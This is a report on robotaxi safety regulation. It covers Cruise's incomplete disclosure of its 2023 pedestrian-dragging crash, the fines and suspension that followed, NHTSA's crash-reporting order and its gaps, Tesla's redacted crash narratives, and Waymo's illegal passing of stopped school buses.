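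Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Wood had played, or tried to play, the full version, but that the officials had been unable to see the end. A later exchange supports this. On October 13, Cruise showed the DMV a longer recording from only six cameras, and an official reportedly objected, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" This suggests the officials had seen at least the beginning of the right video. The dispute matters less than Cruise's staff seemed to think, because they could have told the DMV about the dragging in one sentence, with or without a video. Some employees recalled that a colleague had left the meeting relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

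Sworn statements contradict Cruise's account of its dealings with the CPUC. Cruise's representative said he had offered to show the video by telephone on October 3 and that the analyst had declined. The analyst swore that the representative had made no such offer. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), swore that Cruise had never volunteered the footage to her. Internal messages from before the dispute support the representative's account. But when the commission asked for information in writing on October 5, Cruise took the full two weeks allowed, and its answer described the car "pulling out of the lane" without mentioning that a woman was underneath.

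Cruise's afternoon meeting with the city shows that disclosure would have taken little effort. Officials watched the video up to half a dozen times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman beneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two Cruise employees learned of the dragging in that meeting, and one described seeing the car move again as a "jolt of lightning".

### The written reports to NHTSA

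NHTSA's Standing General Order required Cruise to file a report within a day of the crash, covering "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's report left out the dragging, which the paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about. The deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging that morning, approved the draft, as did the communications director. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video, which showed the dragging.

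Some employees argued that the order required only a description of the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading because the order used the term "post-crash". In the follow-up report a week later, which no lawyer reviewed, Cruise stated that there were "no updates". The paralegal had asked colleagues whether there was any news, and one had said no, thinking the question was about the woman's medical condition.

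Cruise corrected the account only in its 30-day report in early November, after General Motors (GM) urged it to. One of Cruise's lawyers argued against including the dragging because the upcoming recall notice would cover it.

### The order of October 24

The DMV gave two separate grounds for suspending Cruise's deployment permit, which covered its public service. The first was safety. Because the car had tried to pull over with a pedestrian beneath it, the DMV said Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved.

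The second ground was misrepresentation. California can suspend a company that has misrepresented information about the safety of its technology, and the DMV based this finding on Cruise's silence about the dragging at their October 3 meeting. The DMV reasoned that the omission had made it harder to judge the cars and so put the public at risk. It did not identify a false statement in the meeting.

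The department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing at the same time, again citing both the car's behaviour and the omission. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Under the CPUC's rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended the company's right to carry passengers without a driver.

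The DMV's safety reason for the suspension was a single crash. It did not cite the fire truck, the stalled cars or any of the city's complaints. In principle, it could have suspended Cruise for the dragging even if the company had fully disclosed it.

The timing suggests that the safety ground alone was not enough to prompt the suspension. The DMV received the full video on October 13 and ordered an "immediate" suspension 11 days later. On October 16, its officials accused Cruise of misleading them. That evening, a Cruise employee reported that a DMV official still wanted to close out the incident "before moving on to our ramp up plan". This is the employee's own summary of a telephone call, and he had a reason to sound hopeful. If it is accurate, at least one official who knew about the dragging was still considering a larger fleet.

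The conditions for getting the permits back were mainly technical, though. Five of the eight things the DMV asked for concerned the cause of the crash and the safety of the cars, and the other three concerned disclosure.

### The recall, the fines and the end of the service

California's order did not apply in other states, but Cruise told NHTSA on October 27 that it was pausing driverless service everywhere. On November 2 it filed its recall of the software that had caused the dragging. On October 16, NHTSA had opened its own investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The investigation covered four incidents, two of which the agency knew about only from social media.

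The fines came in the following year:

- In June 2024, the CPUC approved a settlement of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which Cruise had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept stricter reporting requirements for at least two years.
- In November, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms, as they announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

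The penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise failed to report. No agency fined the company for how the car drove. GM settled with the injured woman for at least $8 million, according to a person who spoke to Reuters for a story carried by Claims Journal.

San Francisco opposed the CPUC settlement as Cruise had proposed it. *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) asked the commission to do its own fact-finding instead of relying on reports that Cruise had paid for. It also asked for rules for handing over complete video and audio after a crash, which was sensible because the affair had centered on who had seen which video.

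Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. By late 2024, Cruise was testing with safety drivers in three American cities and planned to offer rides through Uber's app. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### Would candour have saved Cruise?

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound". Koopman agreed that Cruise's handling of the disclosure, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations. Cruise's friendly relations with the DMV before October 16 support this view. The DMV's director was due to discuss expansion on the day he was briefed about the crash, and the department was angry about having been misled.

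Quinn Emanuel did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive, noting that Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and had shown it to the city. San Francisco objected to the use of its own meeting as proof of good faith, and the investigators had interviewed no regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation. A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, so this does not prove what any individual was thinking, but it is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on bad internet and poor coordination.

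The other reading is that the state should have restricted Cruise before the crash. Koopman also holds this view, arguing that the many incidents with emergency crews were ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. A blocked firehouse may be weak evidence of what a car will do after hitting someone, and none of the incidents described above exposed the fault that caused the dragging. But the incidents did show that the cars often chose a bad place to stop when something unusual happened, which was a reason to keep the fleet small until Cruise had fixed the problem.

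San Francisco had asked the CPUC to keep the paid service out of downtown and away from peak hours, and to let the fleet grow in fixed steps. The crash happened downtown, at Fifth and Market Streets. A downtown ban might have kept the car away from that corner, though Cruise could still have sent it there under its separate permission for free rides.

The earlier incidents justified limiting where and how fast Cruise could expand, but probably not a complete shutdown. The dragging of a pedestrian justified taking the cars off the road until the new software was ready, even if Cruise had been fully honest about it. Honesty would probably have shortened the suspension and spared the company the fines. It is less clear that honesty would have saved the business, which GM kept going for another year and then closed for commercial reasons.

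### Arizona and Uber in 2018

Arizona acted faster after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on March 18, 2018. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Uber had stopped its tests on its own the day after the crash, whereas Cruise kept its driverless cars in service in San Francisco until the DMV stopped them.

Arizona's rules were no stronger than California's, and Ducey had welcomed Uber's cars in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a test permit. The outcome in Tempe was worse, but the public also learned much more, much sooner. Three days after the crash, the police released video of Herzberg in the car's path and of the backup driver looking down. Ducey called the video "disturbing and alarming" in his letter to Uber. In San Francisco, reporters saw a clip that ended at the impact, and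 the DMV waited 11 days for a copy of the whole recording.

The NTSB reported in November 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the backup driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing its risks poorly and doing little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when an automated system usually works. Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of the drivers. The software was also flawed because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

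Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but the car's backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The Cruise car had no backup driver to blame, and the only criminal case against the company concerned its reporting of the crash.

The NTSB also criticised Arizona for its weak oversight of testing. It recommended that the state make companies submit a plan for managing the risks, including inattentive backup drivers, and have experts review the plan before any test began. Arizona now accepts a written statement from robotaxi companies, which falls well short of that recommendation.

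## What crash reports must contain and what they leave out

Reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) are still the main public source on robotaxi crashes in the United States. Cruise filed its false 2023 report under this order. NHTSA issued the order on June 29, 2021, and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021). Before then, how soon the agency learned of a crash varied by manufacturer.

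### Which crashes companies must report

The order applies only to the carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators that NHTSA has named in it. It covers both ADS and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury, death or property damage. A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for instance if it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide. A crash counts for reporting if the automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

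A company has five days to report a crash in which:

- somebody dies or goes to hospital
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or anyone else outside a car
- an air bag opens
- a vehicle needs towing (for ADS crashes only)

Less serious ADS crashes go into a report due on the 15th of the following month. These include any crash with expected damage above $1,000. Crashes with less expected damage are included only if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

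The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report the crash even if it hasn't yet checked the facts. It must update the report if it later learns something materially new, but it doesn't have to search for new information. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

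### What changed in 2025

The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash. In 2023, NHTSA allowed five days if the only consequence was an air bag deployment or a tow, according to *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) by the law firm Buchalter. Since June 16, 2025, companies have had five days for every serious crash, including fatal ones. They also no longer have to file a second report after ten days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

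| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip, or pedestrian or cyclist hit | One day | Five days |
| Air bag or tow-away only | Five days (one day until 2023) | Five days |
| Minor ADS crash | Monthly, however small the damage | Monthly, if the damage exceeds $1,000, the robotaxi hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
| Updates | At fixed intervals | Only when there is new information |
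| Month with no crashes | Report still due | No report |
| Several companies involved | Each reports | One reports, unless the others know something different |

Most of this is routine and sensible. The longer deadline is a trade-off, because a company that takes five days can write a more accurate report, but NHTSA may not know about a dangerous fault in the meantime.

The $1,000 threshold excludes crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi and does little damage. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which the robotaxi was standing still. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA said that companies must still report such crashes if there is an injury, but the order itself requires a report only if the injury leads to a trip to hospital. If a passenger goes home with a sore neck after a bump from behind that does $900 of damage, the company need not report it. Crash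 counts from before and after June 2025 should not be compared without adjusting for the threshold.

NHTSA published that notice in May 2026, when it asked the White House budget office for permission to keep collecting the reports for three more years. It had received 14 comments, many proposing changes, and decided not to change the order. It also plans to turn the order, which expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

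### Reading one report

In September 2026, a car rear-ended a Waymo in Atlanta. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces what Waymo told NHTSA in its entry *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

At 3:46 a.m., the Waymo was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane, with its ADS on. A passenger car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. The Waymo "sustained damage", and a passenger in it "alleged moderate injury". The company filed this as a monthly report.

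By Waymo's account, the other driver appears to be at fault, since a car waiting at a red light can do little to cause a crash. The other driver has no chance to reply, and Waymo did not mention how long its car had been standing there or how sharply it had stopped. Those details matter because a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to a rear-end crash that looks like somebody else's fault.

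We can infer from Waymo's use of the monthly form that, as far as the company knew, nobody had gone to hospital, no air bag had opened and no vehicle had needed a tow. The word "moderate" is harder to interpret because it describes what the passenger alleged, and Waymo had no duty to find out whether a doctor agreed.

The report doesn't include the cause of the crash. The other driver may have been drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A police report might show the cause, but NHTSA's public version of the crash report gives the time to the minute and omits the day and the street, so it would be difficult to match to a police report.

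A single report also cannot show whether drivers run into Waymos more often than into other cars, because that comparison requires knowing how far the cars have driven. VDOT, Virginia's transport department, drew NHTSA's attention to research on this question.

### What the federal data leave out

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how many miles they drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that a company with more crashes may have more cars on the road. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the independent analyst Motorhead (2026), reports that Tesla's driverless robotaxis had three crashes a month from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September. Crash counts alone don't show whether the cars drove worse or the fleet grew, so Motorhead had to find mileage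 figures elsewhere.

The second gap is that the order requires a report only when there is a physical impact. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, runs a red light or blocks an ambulance for ten minutes without touching anything, its operator does not have to report it. NHTSA may still hear of it through a complaint or the press. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner had sent links to three videos. The agency put the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and listed no crashes. Speeding past a school is a clear precursor to a crash, but NHTSA learned of the alleged speeding because someone recorded videos and filed a petition.

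Injury data are also unreliable. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, one of whom "alleged they sought medical care", according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The public data list this as a minor injury with hospitalization, which may mean a broken bone or a precautionary visit to a clinic the next day. For a crash in Florida between Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab and a passenger car at 53 mph, Tesla entered the injuries as "unknown", as Loynds (2026) noted in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. A count of reported injuries would therefore include the pothole incident and omit the faster crash, even if people were hurt in it.

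A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its ODD, and the narrative, a written description of what happened. The other fields give facts such as the speed and the type of object the car hit, but usually only the narrative explains how the crash happened.

### What Tesla withheld, and what it then released

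Until the spring of 2026, Tesla withheld the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported. Waymo, Zoox and every other operator published theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Fortune (2026) found Tesla still withholding its narratives in February and got no answer when it asked the company for comment.

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for details missing from reports of Tesla's driver-assistance crashes. Tesla argued in court that releasing them would cause it "financial and economic harm", Electrek reported. The company said competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musks Tesla cries competitive harm over self driving crash data disclosure*.

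In April 2026, a federal judge found that the crash narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential because disclosing them would harm Tesla competitively, but that NHTSA had not shown the same for the operational design domain (ODD) data, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

The argument has some force for software versions, because a rival that could match thousands of crashes to versions might learn which versions had improved the driving. It is weaker for narratives, since most are a few sentences about a car park or a junction, and Tesla's competitors publish theirs without obvious harm.

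Tesla then undercut its own case. In May, weeks after the ruling, it refiled all 17 of its robotaxi crash reports with the narratives public. They covered July 2025 to March 2026, when every car involved had a safety monitor on board. Electrek printed all of them, and they sort roughly as follows:

- In seven crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was standing still or creeping forward. One was a pedicab that clipped its mirror.
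- In eight, the Tesla struck something stationary, such as a metal chain, a trailer hitch or an electricity pole.
- In the other two, a reversing car hit the Tesla, and a dog ran into it.

Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy for months, concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault and that Tesla had hurt itself by hiding this, which seems right. Worse, the narratives revealed that a remote employee was driving in two of the eight collisions with stationary objects. In July 2025, a car would not move and the safety monitor asked for help. The remote driver took over, steered up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both were within Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, which made the crashes milder but did not prevent them.

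By November 2026, Motorhead had counted five crashes involving a remote driver among Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes. Tesla had reported its automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five. In two of them, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the field for who was driving and had mentioned one only in the narrative. Anyone relying on the other fields would have blamed the software for a person's mistake. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

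Tesla's practice changed during 2026, but only for robotaxis. It published the narrative of the Dallas pothole incident, for example, but continued to withhold details of crashes involving driver assistance in its customers' cars, including fatal ones. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two cases in which a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane, another vehicle hit it and its driver died. In both crash reports, Tesla had withheld all three items that companies are permitted to withhold. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deaths, traced through similarly redacted records.

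In a June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allowed this. They pointed out that the agency's chief counsel reviews confidentiality claims and can reject them. The April ruling makes rejecting them harder, since NHTSA had argued on Tesla's side and won on the narratives. A new regulation could settle the matter by requiring a basic public account of every crash and letting companies withhold only real technical secrets.

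### California's new data rules

California's new regulations should provide some of the data on stalls and mileage that San Francisco lacked in 2023. The DMV adopted the rules on April 28, 2026, and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Companies must now report miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking to the California DMV, and give it more information about collisions. They will report monthly or quarterly, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV can also demand specific information about an incident on a public road, a power that would have helped it after the Cruise crash.

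The mileage data will let the state calculate rates. The immobilisation data cover only driverless cars and include the stalls that the federal order leaves out. The DMV counts a manual intervention when a person gets in and drives the car, or when a remote driver helps a car that has no controls.

Of the new measures, hard braking comes closest to a count of near misses, but it is ambiguous. A robotaxi may brake hard because it detected a cyclist too late, or because it reacted correctly when a child ran out. The numbers will probably be most useful for spotting a sudden change after a software update.

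The DMV used to count disengagements, meaning every time a car left autonomous mode during testing. It dropped this measure because the count mixed precautionary takeovers with dangerous ones and gave little insight into safety. The replacement category, system failures, applies when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the automated driving system from driving reliably.

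This is clearer but may be too narrow, because software can do something dangerous without malfunctioning. Exponent found no malfunction behind the Cruise dragging, for instance. If a test driver takes over to prevent something dangerous while the software is working as designed, a company could argue that no system failure occurred.

Through a separate process, the police can send a company a notice when its car commits a moving violation, but these notices cover only the violations an officer catches. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus with no police around would not appear in any of the new safety measures.

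Some of the regulations took effect immediately, and the DMV said it would phase in others "over the coming months". It did not specify in its announcement which group included the data rules. Those rules apply only in California, so they don't require mileage or stall counts for Tesla's service in Texas or Waymo's in Georgia.

### Should companies report more, or less?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, wants to reduce what they must report, mainly because of the workload. NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance crash reports a year, but the Alliance replied that companies must examine every crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies. It cited the injury, death and damage claims that carmakers submitted under a separate rule, which averaged about 18,000 a year from 2018 to 2022. Level 2 steering assistance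 was available in about half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, so the work will grow.

The Alliance also argued that the data are of little use because they lack context, such as miles driven. It asked NHTSA to:

- drop Level 2 crashes entirely
- exclude minor property damage, since a light knock to an expensive sensor can exceed $1,000
- count a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it, instead of 30
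- allow five business days instead of five calendar days

It would support a national database if the law barred states and cities from requiring their own reports.

The objection about workload is fair for a company with millions of customers' cars, which may learn of a crash from a lawyer's letter months later, but it has little to do with robotaxis. Robotaxi operators own or control their cars, receive data from them continuously and usually know about a crash within seconds. NHTSA estimates the order's total burden at 19,208 hours a year, or about nine full-time jobs across the industry. The Alliance thinks this is far too low, but even several times as many hours would be modest.

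The complaint about missing context is correct, but the obvious remedy is for companies to supply the mileage. The two senators asked for it, along with fleet sizes, road types and operating conditions.

The five-second window would be especially harmful because, as Markey and Blumenthal observed, a driver may switch off a system that is driving badly moments before impact. A robotaxi has no driver on board to do that, but Tesla's remote staff take over cars that are stuck. If a remote driver took control and hit a fence ten seconds later, the shorter window might leave the crash out of the record.

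On near misses, the senators want companies to report blocked emergency vehicles, sudden or unplanned stops, traffic violations, and incidents involving school buses, pedestrians or cyclists, even if nobody gets hurt. Koopman thinks Cruise's run-ins with fire crews were ample warning, which supports the senators' position. Consumer Reports argued more generally, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, that mandatory incident reporting "remains essential" to NHTSA's work.

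Near misses are statistically useful because they are far more common than crashes. Suppose a robotaxi would hit a child once in every 500 times it illegally passed a school bus. On average, 499 illegal passes would occur before the first crash appeared in a regulator's data, but a regulator that counted the passes themselves could act after the first few.

NHTSA refused in May 2026, citing the burden. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, and argued that it already gets information from complaints and the media. Those sources sometimes work, as the school-zone petition shows, but they depend on someone seeing the problem. If a robotaxi drives badly on an empty street at night, only its own cameras record it.

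A stronger objection than the burden of reporting is that "near miss" has no agreed definition. A company with good sensors and honest staff would report more near misses than a careless one and look worse as a result. The senators' list largely avoids this problem because most of the events on it are easy to recognise. For example, an operator can check its video to see whether a car passed a school bus with its stop arm out. NHTSA could start with a few such events and add vaguer kinds of near miss once researchers agree on how to measure them.

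VDOT warned NHTSA that cutting the federal requirements could lead other states to follow California and create their own reporting programmes, which is the patchwork that the Alliance wants to prevent.

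## Waymo cars and schoolchildren

Waymo did not have to report when its cars drove past stopped school buses, so NHTSA learned of the problem from a news story. A school district in Texas found most of the publicly known cases on its own cameras. Four months after the first news story about the problem, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in California.

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side, means that children may be about to cross the road.

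### From Atlanta to Austin

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice opening the agency's investigation on October 17. NHTSA knew of only one incident, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

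The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District (ISD) to review its own bus video. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, an assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

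By November 20 the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Its lawyers listed them for Waymo in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one case, a car passed the bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place.

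The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

The district was asking Waymo to suspend service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo argued in its defence that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. If so, taking them off the road might have increased the overall danger to children, because passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers.

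But Waymo had less drastic options than grounding its whole fleet. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suggested that the cars avoid bus stops at the scheduled times, which school districts publish, or treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars that operated near buses. Koopman argued that the company should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain as soon as it realised that the cars were mishandling them. Waymo's overall safety record is a reason not to ground the fleet, but it doesn't justify rejecting these smaller measures.

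NHTSA also put some pressure on Waymo. On November 24, the head of the agency's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The company announced it on a Friday night and said it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

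In the meantime, NHTSA had sent Waymo a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate a rate of violations. It also asked how remote assistance staff decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

### The defect Waymo described

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it filed on December 10.

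The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software calculates that the car is in the way of one, the car moves on. According to Waymo, this feature had never caused the problem before. On August 20, 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With this version, when a car had stopped for a school bus or was about to, the software could calculate that the car was holding up that bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the stop arm was still out.

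Koopman pointed out that a bus stays stopped while its stop arm is out, so a car never needs to get out of its way.

A change to one part of the software had therefore made a rule in another part dangerous. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but mostly on older versions. Koopman argues that those miles could not show how the new version would behave around school buses. This is a serious problem for any company that cites its mileage as proof of safety, because the company keeps changing the software that drove those miles.

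Koopman also speculates that Waymo has moved towards the single-model design, known as end-to-end machine learning. He had predicted that such systems would handle ordinary driving well but be hard to correct in unusual situations, such as when a stop sign is on a school bus and means something different from one on a post. However, Waymo described a clash between two identifiable parts of the software, which fits a modular design at least as well.

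Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in illegal passes. On October 30 a company committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. The new software prioritizes remaining stopped for a school bus over clearing the way.

Waymo was only starting to install the fix on the day it assured the Austin school district that updates were in place, so the assurance was premature. Some of the five later violations may have involved cars that didn't have the fix yet, so they don't prove that it failed.

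Waymo had finished updating all 3,067 cars three weeks before it filed the December recall, and it told NHTSA that no further recall schedule was needed. The recall itself did not change the cars. It seems to have been the formal report of the first failed repair, though Koopman counts it as a second.

Waymo's explanation probably doesn't cover every case. Koopman observed that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed down. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, also told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop. Waymo tied 12 citations to the defect, whereas Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by November 20. Some of those violations may not have led to citations. But Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blamed.

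### The violations after the fix

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24, five more than eight weeks earlier. Excluding the school holidays, that is roughly one a week, compared with 1.5 a week in the autumn, so the fix may have helped, but not much.

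At least one of the later violations was unrelated to the defect that Waymo had fixed. On January 12, a remote agent wrongly told a stopped car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals, and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB established from video that the car had been the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it. The software had not tried to clear the way for anyone, so the November update could not have prevented this violation.

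The car's question suggests that its software could not determine whether the bus's signals were on. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the district to collect data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to The Verge Today's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*. If the cars sometimes misread a bus's lights, changing the rule about priority vehicles would not help.

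The NTSB has described the role of remote assistance only in the January 12 case. It is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that it also took up a violation on March 25. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027. He also noted that NHTSA has a poor record of acting on the NTSB's recommendations about automated vehicles.

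### Are human drivers worse?

Waymo said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its safety board had looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but the company gave no figures in its recall report.

Koopman's rough estimate instead suggests that Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses more often than human drivers did. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers for passing its buses, from which he inferred that about 1% of the area's drivers had done it. Waymo had 24 violations from a local fleet of about 200 cars, or 12%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because robotaxis drive all day. In early 2026, Waymo's cars averaged over 1,300 miles a week each, about five times as far as an ordinary car. Adjusting for mileage would cut the gap from twelvefold to two- or threefold. The estimate also mixes violations from before and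 after the update, so it doesn't directly refute Waymo's claim, but it doesn't support it either.

An assistant chief of the district's police said that about 98% of the people who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. A ticket gives a human driver a reason to be more careful, whereas a Waymo's behaviour changes only when its engineers find the cause of the violation and change the software.

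### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a company's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

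That is weaker evidence than it seems, because illegal passes could have become much rarer per mile after the fix even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Waymo's weekly mileage also grew, and by then people were looking for violations.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) noted that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out a rate. Waymo had reported 12 citations from before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted all of those, more than 12 incidents must have followed the fix, since NHTSA says most did. Only about seven of those in Austin had become public.

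Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because all the later incidents could have happened between November and March. If true, it is encouraging, since Austin's cameras had been catching about one violation a week. But an absence of citations shows much less in a city like Atlanta, where, as Koopman noted, the reports depended on people seeing a violation as it happened.

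The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Even if Waymo's cars have committed no more violations since March, the company took about six months to solve the problem after the first violation it knew of. More than four months before the problem was solved, Waymo had told Austin that the updates were in place.

### The collision in Santa Monica

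At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica and turned left into 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

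Waymo published its own account five days later, in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). According to the company, the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo's computer model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so by these figures the human driver would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

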